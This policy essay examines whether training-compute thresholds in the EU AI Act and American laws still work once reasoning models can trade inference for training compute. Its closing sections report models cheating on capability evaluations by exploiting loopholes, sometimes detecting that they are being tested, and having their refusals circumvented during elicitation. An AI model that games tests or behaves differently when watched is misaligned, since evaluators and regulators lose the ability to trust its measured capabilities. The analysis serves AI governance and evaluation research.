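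Efficient training clearly accounts for some of R1's performance. DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier model DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts V3's training at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some observers doubted this figure because V3 seemed too good for a model trained with so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B took around twice as much compute and does significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, since Llama lacks many of V3's architectural improvements. Neither V3 nor Llama 3 70B is a reasoning model like o1, so long chains of thought at inference do not explain the gap.

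Even so, according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of its reasoning model R1, which was built on an older base model. Some of what looks like efficient training is therefore the product of inference that DeepSeek ran earlier. A third possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions media reports that researchers at OpenAI suspected this, but it has not been established. If it were true, R1 would be an example of distillation, which Caparelli Piochi treats as a separate way to stay under the threshold.

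Applying Epoch AI's factors to R1 gives a rough estimate. A threefold gain from extended thinking alone would make R1's 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute equivalent to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the European threshold, and reasoning training would add another factor of three. But the factors come from other companies' models, and Epoch AI declined to make the estimate for DeepSeek because it had too few data points and because V3's reliance on R1 would make the result hard to interpret. DeepSeek's own records don't separate the effects of training and inference, since accuracy and chain-of-thought length rose together during R1-Zero's training. Isolating the effect of inference would require testing R1 with several amounts of inference compute to find how much it needs to match a model that answers at once and took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

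R1 shows that a model trained with less compute than the threshold can reach the frontier, but it does not show that inference was the main reason. This matters for policy because a rule that limited or counted inference would do nothing about a developer who reached the frontier by training more efficiently.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that better isolates the effect of inference. Researchers ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, with recursive self-aggregation, a technique that repeatedly combines the model's own attempts. The model then performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. The gain came from how the researchers ran the model, so nobody could have predicted it from the model's training compute.

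In their other example, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. By Ord's rule, that much extra inference is worth only 1.3 to 1.9 times the training compute. This can put one model ahead of another that is already close, but it cannot bring a small model up to the frontier.

### Copies, theft and open weights

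Ord also expected inference-time compute to reduce some risks once a model is in use. After training a frontier model, a developer can use the same chips to run it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has estimated that this would allow millions of simultaneous copies. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the developer can run only a hundredth as many, or run the same number far more slowly. The first systems to match people at a given job might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study the systems before they spread.

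For similar reasons, Ord's original essay treats theft and open release as less of a concern. Someone who steals a model's parameters avoids the cost of training but must still pay for inference, so the theft is worth less if inference makes up most of the cost. Likewise, an open-weight model that needs huge amounts of inference is less useful to the people who download it than an equally capable model that is cheap to run.

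In the GovAI version, Ord adds "somewhat" to both claims and makes an important exception for a thief who wants good results on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. This thief does not have to run the model at scale, so they can afford more inference per task, which makes more models good enough. The same exception applies to open-weight models.

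The appendix to Ord's original essay contains the arithmetic behind this exception. Leaving out constants, it gives the total compute over a model's lifetime as

parameters × training tokens + post-training compute + answers × parameters × tokens per answer

The last term dominates when a model gives billions of answers, so even doubling the length of each answer adds a lot of compute, but it barely matters when the model gives only a hundred. Suppose an attacker asks R1 100 questions and allows 10 million tokens for each, split across many attempts because the model can handle only 128,000 tokens at once. This would take about 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.002% of the compute used to train R1.

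Goemans and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Ord about open models. They argue that safeguards work best on closed models, so current governance depends on closed models keeping a lead. Inference compute narrows that lead, because a malicious user who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards may be able to use an open model with a larger budget instead. Ord is mostly concerned with the cost of using a model widely, while Goemans and colleagues are concerned with a small number of harmful uses. Thresholds exist mainly to prevent severe harm, and a few uses may be enough to cause it, so Goemans and colleagues have the better argument on this question.

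High running costs may not limit widespread use for long either. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the price of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, a hundred times as much inference would cost no more than the original amount after about 13 months. With his more conservative factor of 27, it would take 17 months. His estimates vary enormously with the method, and part of the fall comes from newer and smaller models, which wouldn't reduce the cost of running an older stolen model. Still, high running costs seem more likely to delay widespread use by a year or two than to prevent it permanently.

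### What a first filter can miss

Heim and Koessler defended training-compute thresholds in May 2024, four months before o1 appeared. They pointed out that developers can estimate training compute early and cheaply, and that a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model. Training compute also rises with a developer's spending. At the prices they assumed, the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million, and the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $70 million, so the rules would mostly spare small firms and universities. They concluded that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter". Models that exceed it should undergo capability tests, and the results should determine which safeguards they need.

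This design works well for large models that turn out to be harmless. The developer loses some time and money, but once tests show little risk, the regulator can drop any precautions. Ord's argument is about small models that turn out to be dangerous. A model below the threshold may never be tested, in which case better tests would not help. Calling the threshold only a filter does not answer his argument, because the mistake he describes is the filter letting a dangerous model skip the tests.

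Heim and Koessler also argued that thresholds have the advantage of being hard to circumvent, because a developer cannot simply use less training compute and keep the same capabilities. Reasoning models have weakened this claim more than any other in their paper. It still partly holds, because a company that shifts compute from training to inference pays for it again with every answer. That gives a business with millions of customers a good commercial reason not to make the shift just to avoid regulation, but the reason doesn't apply to someone who needs only a few answers.

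They partly anticipated this difficulty, warning that pre-training might one day matter less for a model's final abilities, which would make training compute a worse proxy. They recommended adding other measures as that happened. They also accepted that improvements after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, and advised regulators to account for this only indirectly. Their design therefore already had to tolerate an error at least as large as a tenfold gain from reasoning.

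The natural remedy is to lower the threshold, by an amount that depends on the disputed maximum gain from reasoning. If reasoning is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, lowering the European threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would compensate. If Ord's thousandfold gain is realistic, the threshold would have to fall to 10²² FLOP, the level above which MIRI's proposed agreement would require developers to declare their training runs and seek approval. A threshold that low would cover a great many harmless models and lose much of its purpose as a filter.

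Ord suggests a compromise in which the rules would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP but, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, only those whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He admits that this would blur a clear line. It would also change less than it seems to, because the leading models are now all reasoning models, and their threshold would be 10²⁴.

Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated, even without reasoning models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two months. At that rate, ordinary progress would bring another tenfold gain in about seven months. The estimate is tentative, and it probably overlaps with the gain from reasoning, since better reasoning is one way models have become more efficient. But if it is even roughly right, a regulator who corrected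 the threshold for inference would soon have to correct it again.

The wider literature has mostly settled on a middle position. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews critics and defenders of thresholds and concludes that thresholds remain useful for initial screening but are insufficient on their own. It also calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier." That is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But the evidence from MIRI's fellow suggests that training compute still limits what a model can do with more inference. That is enough for a threshold to work as an initial filter, provided that regulators set it low enough and keep adjusting it.

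### Adding inference to the total

A regulator might try to repair the threshold by counting inference as well as training. R1 shows why a simple total doesn't work. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At two operations per active parameter per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens costs

2 × 37 billion × 10,000 = 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

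R1's training compute falls 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP short of the European threshold. That gap equals the compute R1 uses to give about 8.8 billion answers. If inference counted, a service that gave 100 million answers a day would push R1 over the threshold in three months, while R1 would stay below it if nobody used the model. But answering questions does not make R1 more capable.

The total would measure how much people use a model, and a single dangerous use would barely change it. Someone who used 10 million tokens to plan an attack would add only as much to the total as 1,000 ordinary answers. R1 would have to write about 88 trillion tokens on one task to cross the threshold.

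Such a rule would also lose the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler valued. Nobody could know the total before release. Inference can run in many places at once, as Ord points out, whereas training usually needs one large data centre. The developer of an open-weight model cannot add up everyone else's use of it. A company could also restart the count by releasing a slightly different version.

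It would make more sense to convert the compute behind one answer using Ord's rule, but the result depends on how long a normal answer is. If 500 tokens are normal, a 10,000-token answer is 20 times the usual length, and R1 performs like a model trained with 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 2,000 are normal, the figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and if 5,000 are normal, it is 5.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The same model giving the same answer could therefore fall above or below the threshold. The factor of 0.7 is also uncertain, since it varies from task to task.

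Caparelli Piochi avoids the conversion by proposing that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call. Regulators would learn something about how a company lets customers use its model. They would learn less about agents, which can make hundreds of calls on one task. For an open-weight model, the declaration could not bind anyone who downloads it.

Popularity can still be a good reason for regulation, because a fault in a widely used system affects more people. Counting users is a simpler way to measure that reach than adding up FLOP. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users to identify widely used systems. The European Union's Digital Services Act already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

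## How laws count the compute of reasoning models

The European Union's AI Act already counts some inference towards its threshold, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The compute a developer uses to generate private training data with a model counts as training compute, but the compute a customer uses to solve a problem with the finished model doesn't. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

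### Presumption and designation in the AI Act

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers must estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep counting, because any later training by the same developer counts toward the same model's total. A company that trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and added 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning after release would have to notify the Commission then.

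A developer can contest the presumption with benchmark results or forecasts, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. Safeguards do not rebut the presumption, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing a systemic risk rather than as evidence that the model poses none.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the leading ones. This power is the Act's main response to the argument that long reasoning makes compute thresholds ineffective. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation, and it can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest.

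DeepSeek-R1 looks like a natural candidate for designation, since it rivalled o1 with about a third of the threshold compute. But the European Commission could not designate models until 2 August 2025, more than six months after R1's release, and by then stronger models had appeared. That matters because the Commission expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to rise over time and does not tie it to any fixed ability. A model that can help a novice with a biological weapon therefore becomes harder to designate for its capabilities when better models come out, even though it stays just as dangerous.

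The Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Act's text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that the Commission "shall adopt" such acts, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary.

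The Commission seems not to have changed the threshold so far. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, mostly concerned other matters, including later dates for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The threshold in the European Commission's text of Article 51, which includes those amendments, is still 10²⁵ FLOP.

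### What counts as training

Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and should always count compute that contributes directly to updating its parameters. The guidelines also give examples of what to include and exclude.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule, though the guidelines do not name it |
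| Writing private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Safety tests | No |
| Answering customers | No, because the Act counts work done before deployment |

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate attempts (16 per question for DeepSeek-R1-Zero) and to update the model's parameters. The updates clearly count. Generating the attempts very probably counts too, because the guidelines count even discarded samples of private synthetic data, on the grounds that the developer needed all of them to find the ones worth keeping. By the same logic, a group of 16 failed attempts counts even though the model learns nothing from it.

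The rule on discarded samples makes a large difference for reasoning models. The Commission estimates the training compute of an ordinary dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, as

6 × parameters × training tokens

Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about 6. If a developer trains a model on everything it generates, generation therefore adds a third to the compute used for the updates. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the samples are equally long, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, so a count that excluded generation would miss 77% of the total.

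Under the exception for public data, a developer could publish the chains of thought it trains on and stop counting the compute that produced them. The Commission made this exception because synthetic text on the internet may be impossible to tell from any other text. Few leading companies would want to use the exception, since publishing the data would give competitors good material for distillation, but a developer that already releases its models openly has less to lose.

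Developers may choose their own estimation method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%. That margin is strict given that the count excludes customers' inference, which alone may make a threefold difference.

### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the pattern for American rules by requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

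California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, kept the general threshold of 10²⁶ and dropped the biological one. It is clearer about reinforcement learning than the European guidelines, because its total expressly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates. From 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, although only the legislature can change them.

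New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further on distillation by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. To know where it stands under Illinois' SB 315, a developer would have to check which compute counts, whether its own size matters, and how the law treats distillation.

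A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is almost 30 times R1's compute of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives regulators a power like the Commission's to designate a model below the compute threshold.

### Are these laws silent on inference?

Ansari compares the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and a non-statutory British code, and finds that none of them contains an obligation that applies to inference. He is right about the numerical triggers, and the same is true of SB 53, which he doesn't include. The compute a model uses to answer a customer doesn't count toward the thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, however long the model reasons.

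The claim goes too far as a description of the whole AI Act. The European compute total includes inference that produces private training data. Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider a model's autonomy and tools, which matter only when the model runs. Developers who contest the presumption are strongly advised to describe the tools they expect the model to use and how much text it can handle at once.

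Under the guidelines, the duty to notify can arise before training begins, and developers of systemic-risk models must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. Ansari's further claim that threshold regimes impose their obligations when the training run is complete does not fully fit these rules. A narrower version of his complaint still holds, because a customer's inference matters under the Act only once something else has brought the model to the Commission's attention.

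### How many models will cross the line

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the European threshold, and two had taken more than 10²⁶, the American one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the American one (90% interval 45 to 148).

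The forecast is based on a projection of the world's total AI compute. It assumes that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the following two years, and that developers divide this share among models of different sizes as they did from 2017 to 2023, before o1 was released. If companies shift more compute to serving customers than the forecast assumes, fewer models will cross the thresholds. If they put it into reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, the totals will rise faster, because both count in Europe. The number of models above a threshold also doesn't directly give the number of cases in which the law applies, since some models never reach the European market and some companies that modify a model may acquire duties of their own.

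Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That steady number would suit a regulator with a small staff. For reasoning models, though, a moving threshold makes the underlying problem worse, because the cut-off rises with the largest training run while models below it keep improving through better training and longer reasoning.

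### A small model with a large teacher

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which another company pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. The pre-training took 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the Commission's formula. The start-up then uses a large open-weight reasoning model, which is above the European threshold, to generate a million chains of thought of 10,000 tokens each. The start-up trains the small model on them and releases the result openly.

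The distillation adds very little to the compute that the laws count for the student. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token, writing the chains takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training the student on them takes 4.2 × 10²⁰. The student's total is still about 6.3 × 10²³, a sixteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one. That total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, even though that training produced the ability the student acquires.

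The three companies have different duties under the AI Act. The teacher's developer must meet the full set of duties for the teacher, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Open release doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from any of these duties. The teacher's developer has no duties for the student, which someone else made.

The company that trained the 7-billion-parameter model is the provider of a general-purpose model, because it used more than 10²³ FLOP and the model generates text. A model this small can meet that test; one of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters. If the licence is genuinely open and the company makes no money from access, the company is exempt from drawing up technical documentation and, if based outside Europe, from appointing a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of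 its training data. The AI Office sent formal requests on 29 August 2026 to more than 30 AI companies that had not published detailed versions of such summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The start-up probably has no duties as a provider. The European Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, that third is 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 500 times what the start-up used for fine-tuning. For a model exactly at the systemic-risk threshold, it would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1's entire training used. Even a company that exceeded the one-third limit on a model without systemic risk would mainly have to document its own changes and data. The start-up may have other duties if it builds the student model into a regulated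 product, such as a recruitment tool.

The one-third rule suits ordinary fine-tuning but works poorly for the distillation of reasoning. It is based on the assumption that a modification using little compute won't change a model much, yet researchers have produced highly capable reasoning models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. The one-third mark is only an indicative criterion for a broader test, whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that the start-up's chains of thought made such a change. Even if it won, the start-up would only need a copyright policy and a data summary, plus documentation if it charged for access. Designating the student model as a systemic risk would be harder still, because a 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to match the most advanced models, even if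 it is very capable in one dangerous field.

The answer might change if the same company developed both the teacher and the student. The guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, and mention distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that a smaller variant remains a general-purpose model if the larger one was. Yet the counting rules exclude the compute that trained the teacher. These positions are consistent if a student made by shrinking the large model inherits its status, while one with its own pre-training run starts a new count. That reading is plausible, but the guidelines do not state it, and the question matters a lot to companies that sell many small models.

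In the United States, SB 53 imposes no obligations on anyone for this student model. The distillation clause in New York's 2025 bill wouldn't have covered it either, because the model falls far below the clause's $5 million threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, generating the reasoning chains and training on them would cost about $1,700, and the total would be less than $500,000 even with the original pre-training included.

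### Thresholds for capability or company size

A threshold could be based on capability itself, which compute only indicates indirectly. The AI Act already defines the regulated class by capability, but it uses compute to presume that a model has that capability. The European Commission says it is looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply relatively easily, and a delegated act could add benchmarks without new legislation. Ansari cites a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues to classify general-purpose models by their performance in four cognitive domains.

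Developers can't run a benchmark on a model before it exists, so compute would still be needed for early warning. Scores also vary with the amount of inference compute allowed in the test, so a rule would have to specify that amount. The choice of benchmark matters even more for the start-up's student model. A test of general ability would miss it, as designation does. A fixed limit on help with biological weapons could catch it, but then every small developer would have to run such a test or pay for one. The Commission could limit the burden by requiring the test only from developers who train on the outputs of a model with systemic risk.

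Company size is easier to check and harder to game. Large companies are the ones that can afford heavy reinforcement learning and expensive inference, so their revenue can indicate risks that training compute misses. However, SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies that exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds. To cover models below the compute threshold, the law would have to make revenue an alternative trigger. Even then, no company-size threshold would cover a start-up that spends $1,700.

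### Declaring an inference budget

Caparelli Piochi's proposed declaration of reasoning budgets would be easy to introduce. He suggests adding it to the EU's Code of Practice as a technical annex and verifying the declarations with auditable logs and signed specifications of the developer's interface. Ansari's survey of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon supports the claim that this is feasible. All four already provide separate counts of reasoning tokens, and Google lets customers of its Gemini 3 models choose among four levels of thinking.

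The weakness is that the unit is a single call, and a customer can make many calls. Anthropic's published limit for one of its higher tiers is 4,000 requests a minute, or 5.76 million a day, subject to separate limits on tokens. Declaring how much compute one account can use in a day would better indicate what the model can do in practice, and companies already set such limits for commercial reasons.

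For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would replace the declaration with a statement in the model's documentation. He accepts that his proposal doesn't cover distillation, which he would handle separately by having developers disclose where a model's training data came from. That disclosure would be more useful than any budget for the start-up's student model, because a regulator could use it to identify small models distilled from dangerous ones.

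### Twenty mechanisms for the inference stage

Ansari proposes a much wider set of tools. His taxonomy contains six mechanisms for monitoring what a model does, seven for verifying that the monitoring is truthful and seven for enforcement. They range from counting tokens and identifying customers to filtering outputs, restricting agents' actions and switching a deployment off. He rates fifteen as deployable now, two as two to three years away, two as needing research and one as speculative.

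"Deployable" here means only that at least one major provider already runs the technical basis of the mechanism, usually for its own purposes, such as billing. A regulator would also need proof that the provider has not falsified its records, and the taxonomy is weakest on this point. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer exist for small models but are far too slow for frontier ones. Secure hardware could provide similar assurance, but none of the four providers offers it through its ordinary model interface.

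The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed on five, but was one step more cautious about signing agents' tool calls and monitoring chains of thought. With the second rater's scores, the count of fifteen would fall to thirteen.

Ansari's more important result is that how well the mechanisms work depends on whom they are used against. He considers three levels of resources for each of four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the model for others, the user, and the person who fine-tunes it. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against a state-level user. None is adequate against a state-level deployer. Secure hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits offer partial protection, and the other seventeen are inadequate. A deployer runs the meters, logs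 and filters, so it can falsify or disable them.

This is a serious objection to relying on these mechanisms in a treaty between rival states. It is a weaker objection in domestic regulation, where most deployers are companies that can lose customers and be fined. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

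The mechanisms also work only if someone other than the user runs the model. Once a person runs the start-up's student model on their own computer, no provider counts its tokens or limits its requests. Ansari acknowledges this gap and would rely on hardware controls instead. But a 7-billion-parameter model can run on an ordinary gaming computer, and regulating such computers would affect millions of people who have nothing to do with the risk.

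### The cost to privacy

Monitoring a training run reveals a company's business secrets, but monitoring queries can reveal an individual's illness, debts or legal trouble. Ansari, citing Bernabei and colleagues, notes that privacy is therefore a greater obstacle to compute governance at inference than in training, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

How much monitoring intrudes on users' privacy depends on what the monitor records. Checking declared budgets requires only token counts, which reveal little about a conversation. But a regulator can't tell a long mathematical proof from a long cyberattack by token counts alone, so finding misuse would also require the content, or at least a program that reads it. If a service gave 100 million answers a day and its filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have 10,000 innocent conversations to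 read each day. Raising the threshold for flagging would spare most of these users but miss more attackers.

Providers already keep some of this material. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for up to 90. Some OpenAI customers can arrange for the company to retain nothing. A hospital has good reason to request this, but so does an attacker who can pass for a legitimate business. A law requiring content logs would have to remove the option for both.

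## What a safety test shows when results depend on thinking time

A developer who decides after a capability test that a model needs no further safeguards usually reasons that, because the model failed the dangerous task in testing, it cannot do it in use. This inference holds only if the evaluators drew out nearly everything the model can do and the model behaved during the test as it would in use. Reasoning models weaken both premises because they can often do more with more thinking time and sometimes detect that they are being tested.

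Neither premise is needed when a model writes a working attack in a test, because writing the attack shows that it can. But the success may not be genuine. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models cheated by exploiting loopholes in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Models can also succeed by remembering answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model released in September 2026, describes a test in which Astra received the details of a known browser flaw and could not turn it into an attack. It then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to break in.

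Evaluators can read the transcripts of successful runs to check whether the model cheated or recalled the answer. A failed run is harder to check, because its transcript does not show what the model would have done with more time or a better setup.

### Why one model has many scores

Whoever runs a trained model decides how long it can write, which tools it has, what it keeps from earlier steps, how many attempts it gets and how to choose among the results. The same model can therefore score differently depending on these choices.

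Elicitation means looking for the setup that gets the best performance from a model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as a way to avoid underestimating models. The methods in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* include better prompts, fine-tuning, getting around refusals and building software around the model. The paper also says that AISI had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated user could achieve.

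The software that connects a model to its task, called a harness, can affect the model's score more than the amount of thinking does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules an agent has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in another harness, at a cost of $19,000. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it decide which notes to carry forward. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

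The better result cost about a quarter less, so a larger budget cannot explain it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public tasks. After OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and condensed conversations, two settings it already uses in its own products, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra show a similar effect.

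A uniform harness is fairer for comparing models, but it is the wrong choice for assessing risk because an attacker will use whatever setup works best. Even with a hundred times more tokens, an evaluator may miss much of what a model can do if the harness discards the model's reasoning after every step.

Refusals lower scores too. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and the answer experts most often give is right 80% of the time. Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 90% when it counted them as right ones. That is 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. OpenAI bases its decision on the higher figure, which is the safer choice because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. For the most dangerous kinds of biological design, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version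 of the model, without the usual refusals.

Some abilities appear only after a very long run. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, but the experts were not allowed to give it any ideas. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. The attack worked on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

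OpenAI therefore calls its evaluations a lower bound, and writes that longer runs, more fine-tuning or different software could bring out more capability. This description is honest, but a lower bound cannot show that a model is unable to do something, so the first premise remains unproven.

### What repeated attempts add

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on one of its simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p = 0.3 of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is about 66% for three attempts and 97% for ten. A model that fails 70% of the time would therefore probably complete the attack for anyone willing to run it a few times.

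Ten attempts are too few to estimate p, the chance of success in one attempt, precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of at least one success in three attempts between 19% and 96%. Attempts also may not be independent outside a test. AISI can reset its network after each attempt, but a company that notices a failed attack may close the gap the attacker used. An attacker can avoid this problem by trying many companies once each.

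The formula is also wrong if p is an average over different tasks. The clearest evidence comes from *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each of which had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved 2 problems and the other four models solved none.

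Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups. Across all of them it solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra averaged 3% in the benchmark run. If it had had that chance on every problem, the probability of six successes in a row on problem 74 would have been less than one in a billion. The average combines two problems that Astra solves every time, three that it solves sometimes and many on which its chance may be close to zero. Repeated attempts help with the three it solves sometimes, but not with any on which its chance is zero. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports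 the same limit for an older model, GPT-5. After running it 32 times on a set of difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI concluded that 100 more attempts would not produce many new solutions. That limit was specific to GPT-5, and a stronger model can have a higher one.

All the solutions to problems 1, 548 and 571 in the table cost more than $300, so Astra would have reached the benchmark's spending limit before finishing any of them. Luck alone therefore does not explain the extra solutions. However, Epoch AI changed the setup as well as the budget, and says that measuring the effect of either would need a more systematic experiment. The five solutions took more than $220,000 of compute, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, so Astra solved two and a half times as many problems with about eleven times the money.

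A low score at a fixed budget can also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs rather than from Epoch AI's controlled runs, so they do not show what Astra would have done with more money. But within two months of the September score, they showed that such problems were not out of reach for AI.

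A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all three attempts, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 63%, at a 95% confidence level. After ten straight failures, it could be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 straight failures, which at $300 per attempt would cost $90,000 for one task. And with a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker would need only about 70 attempts to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

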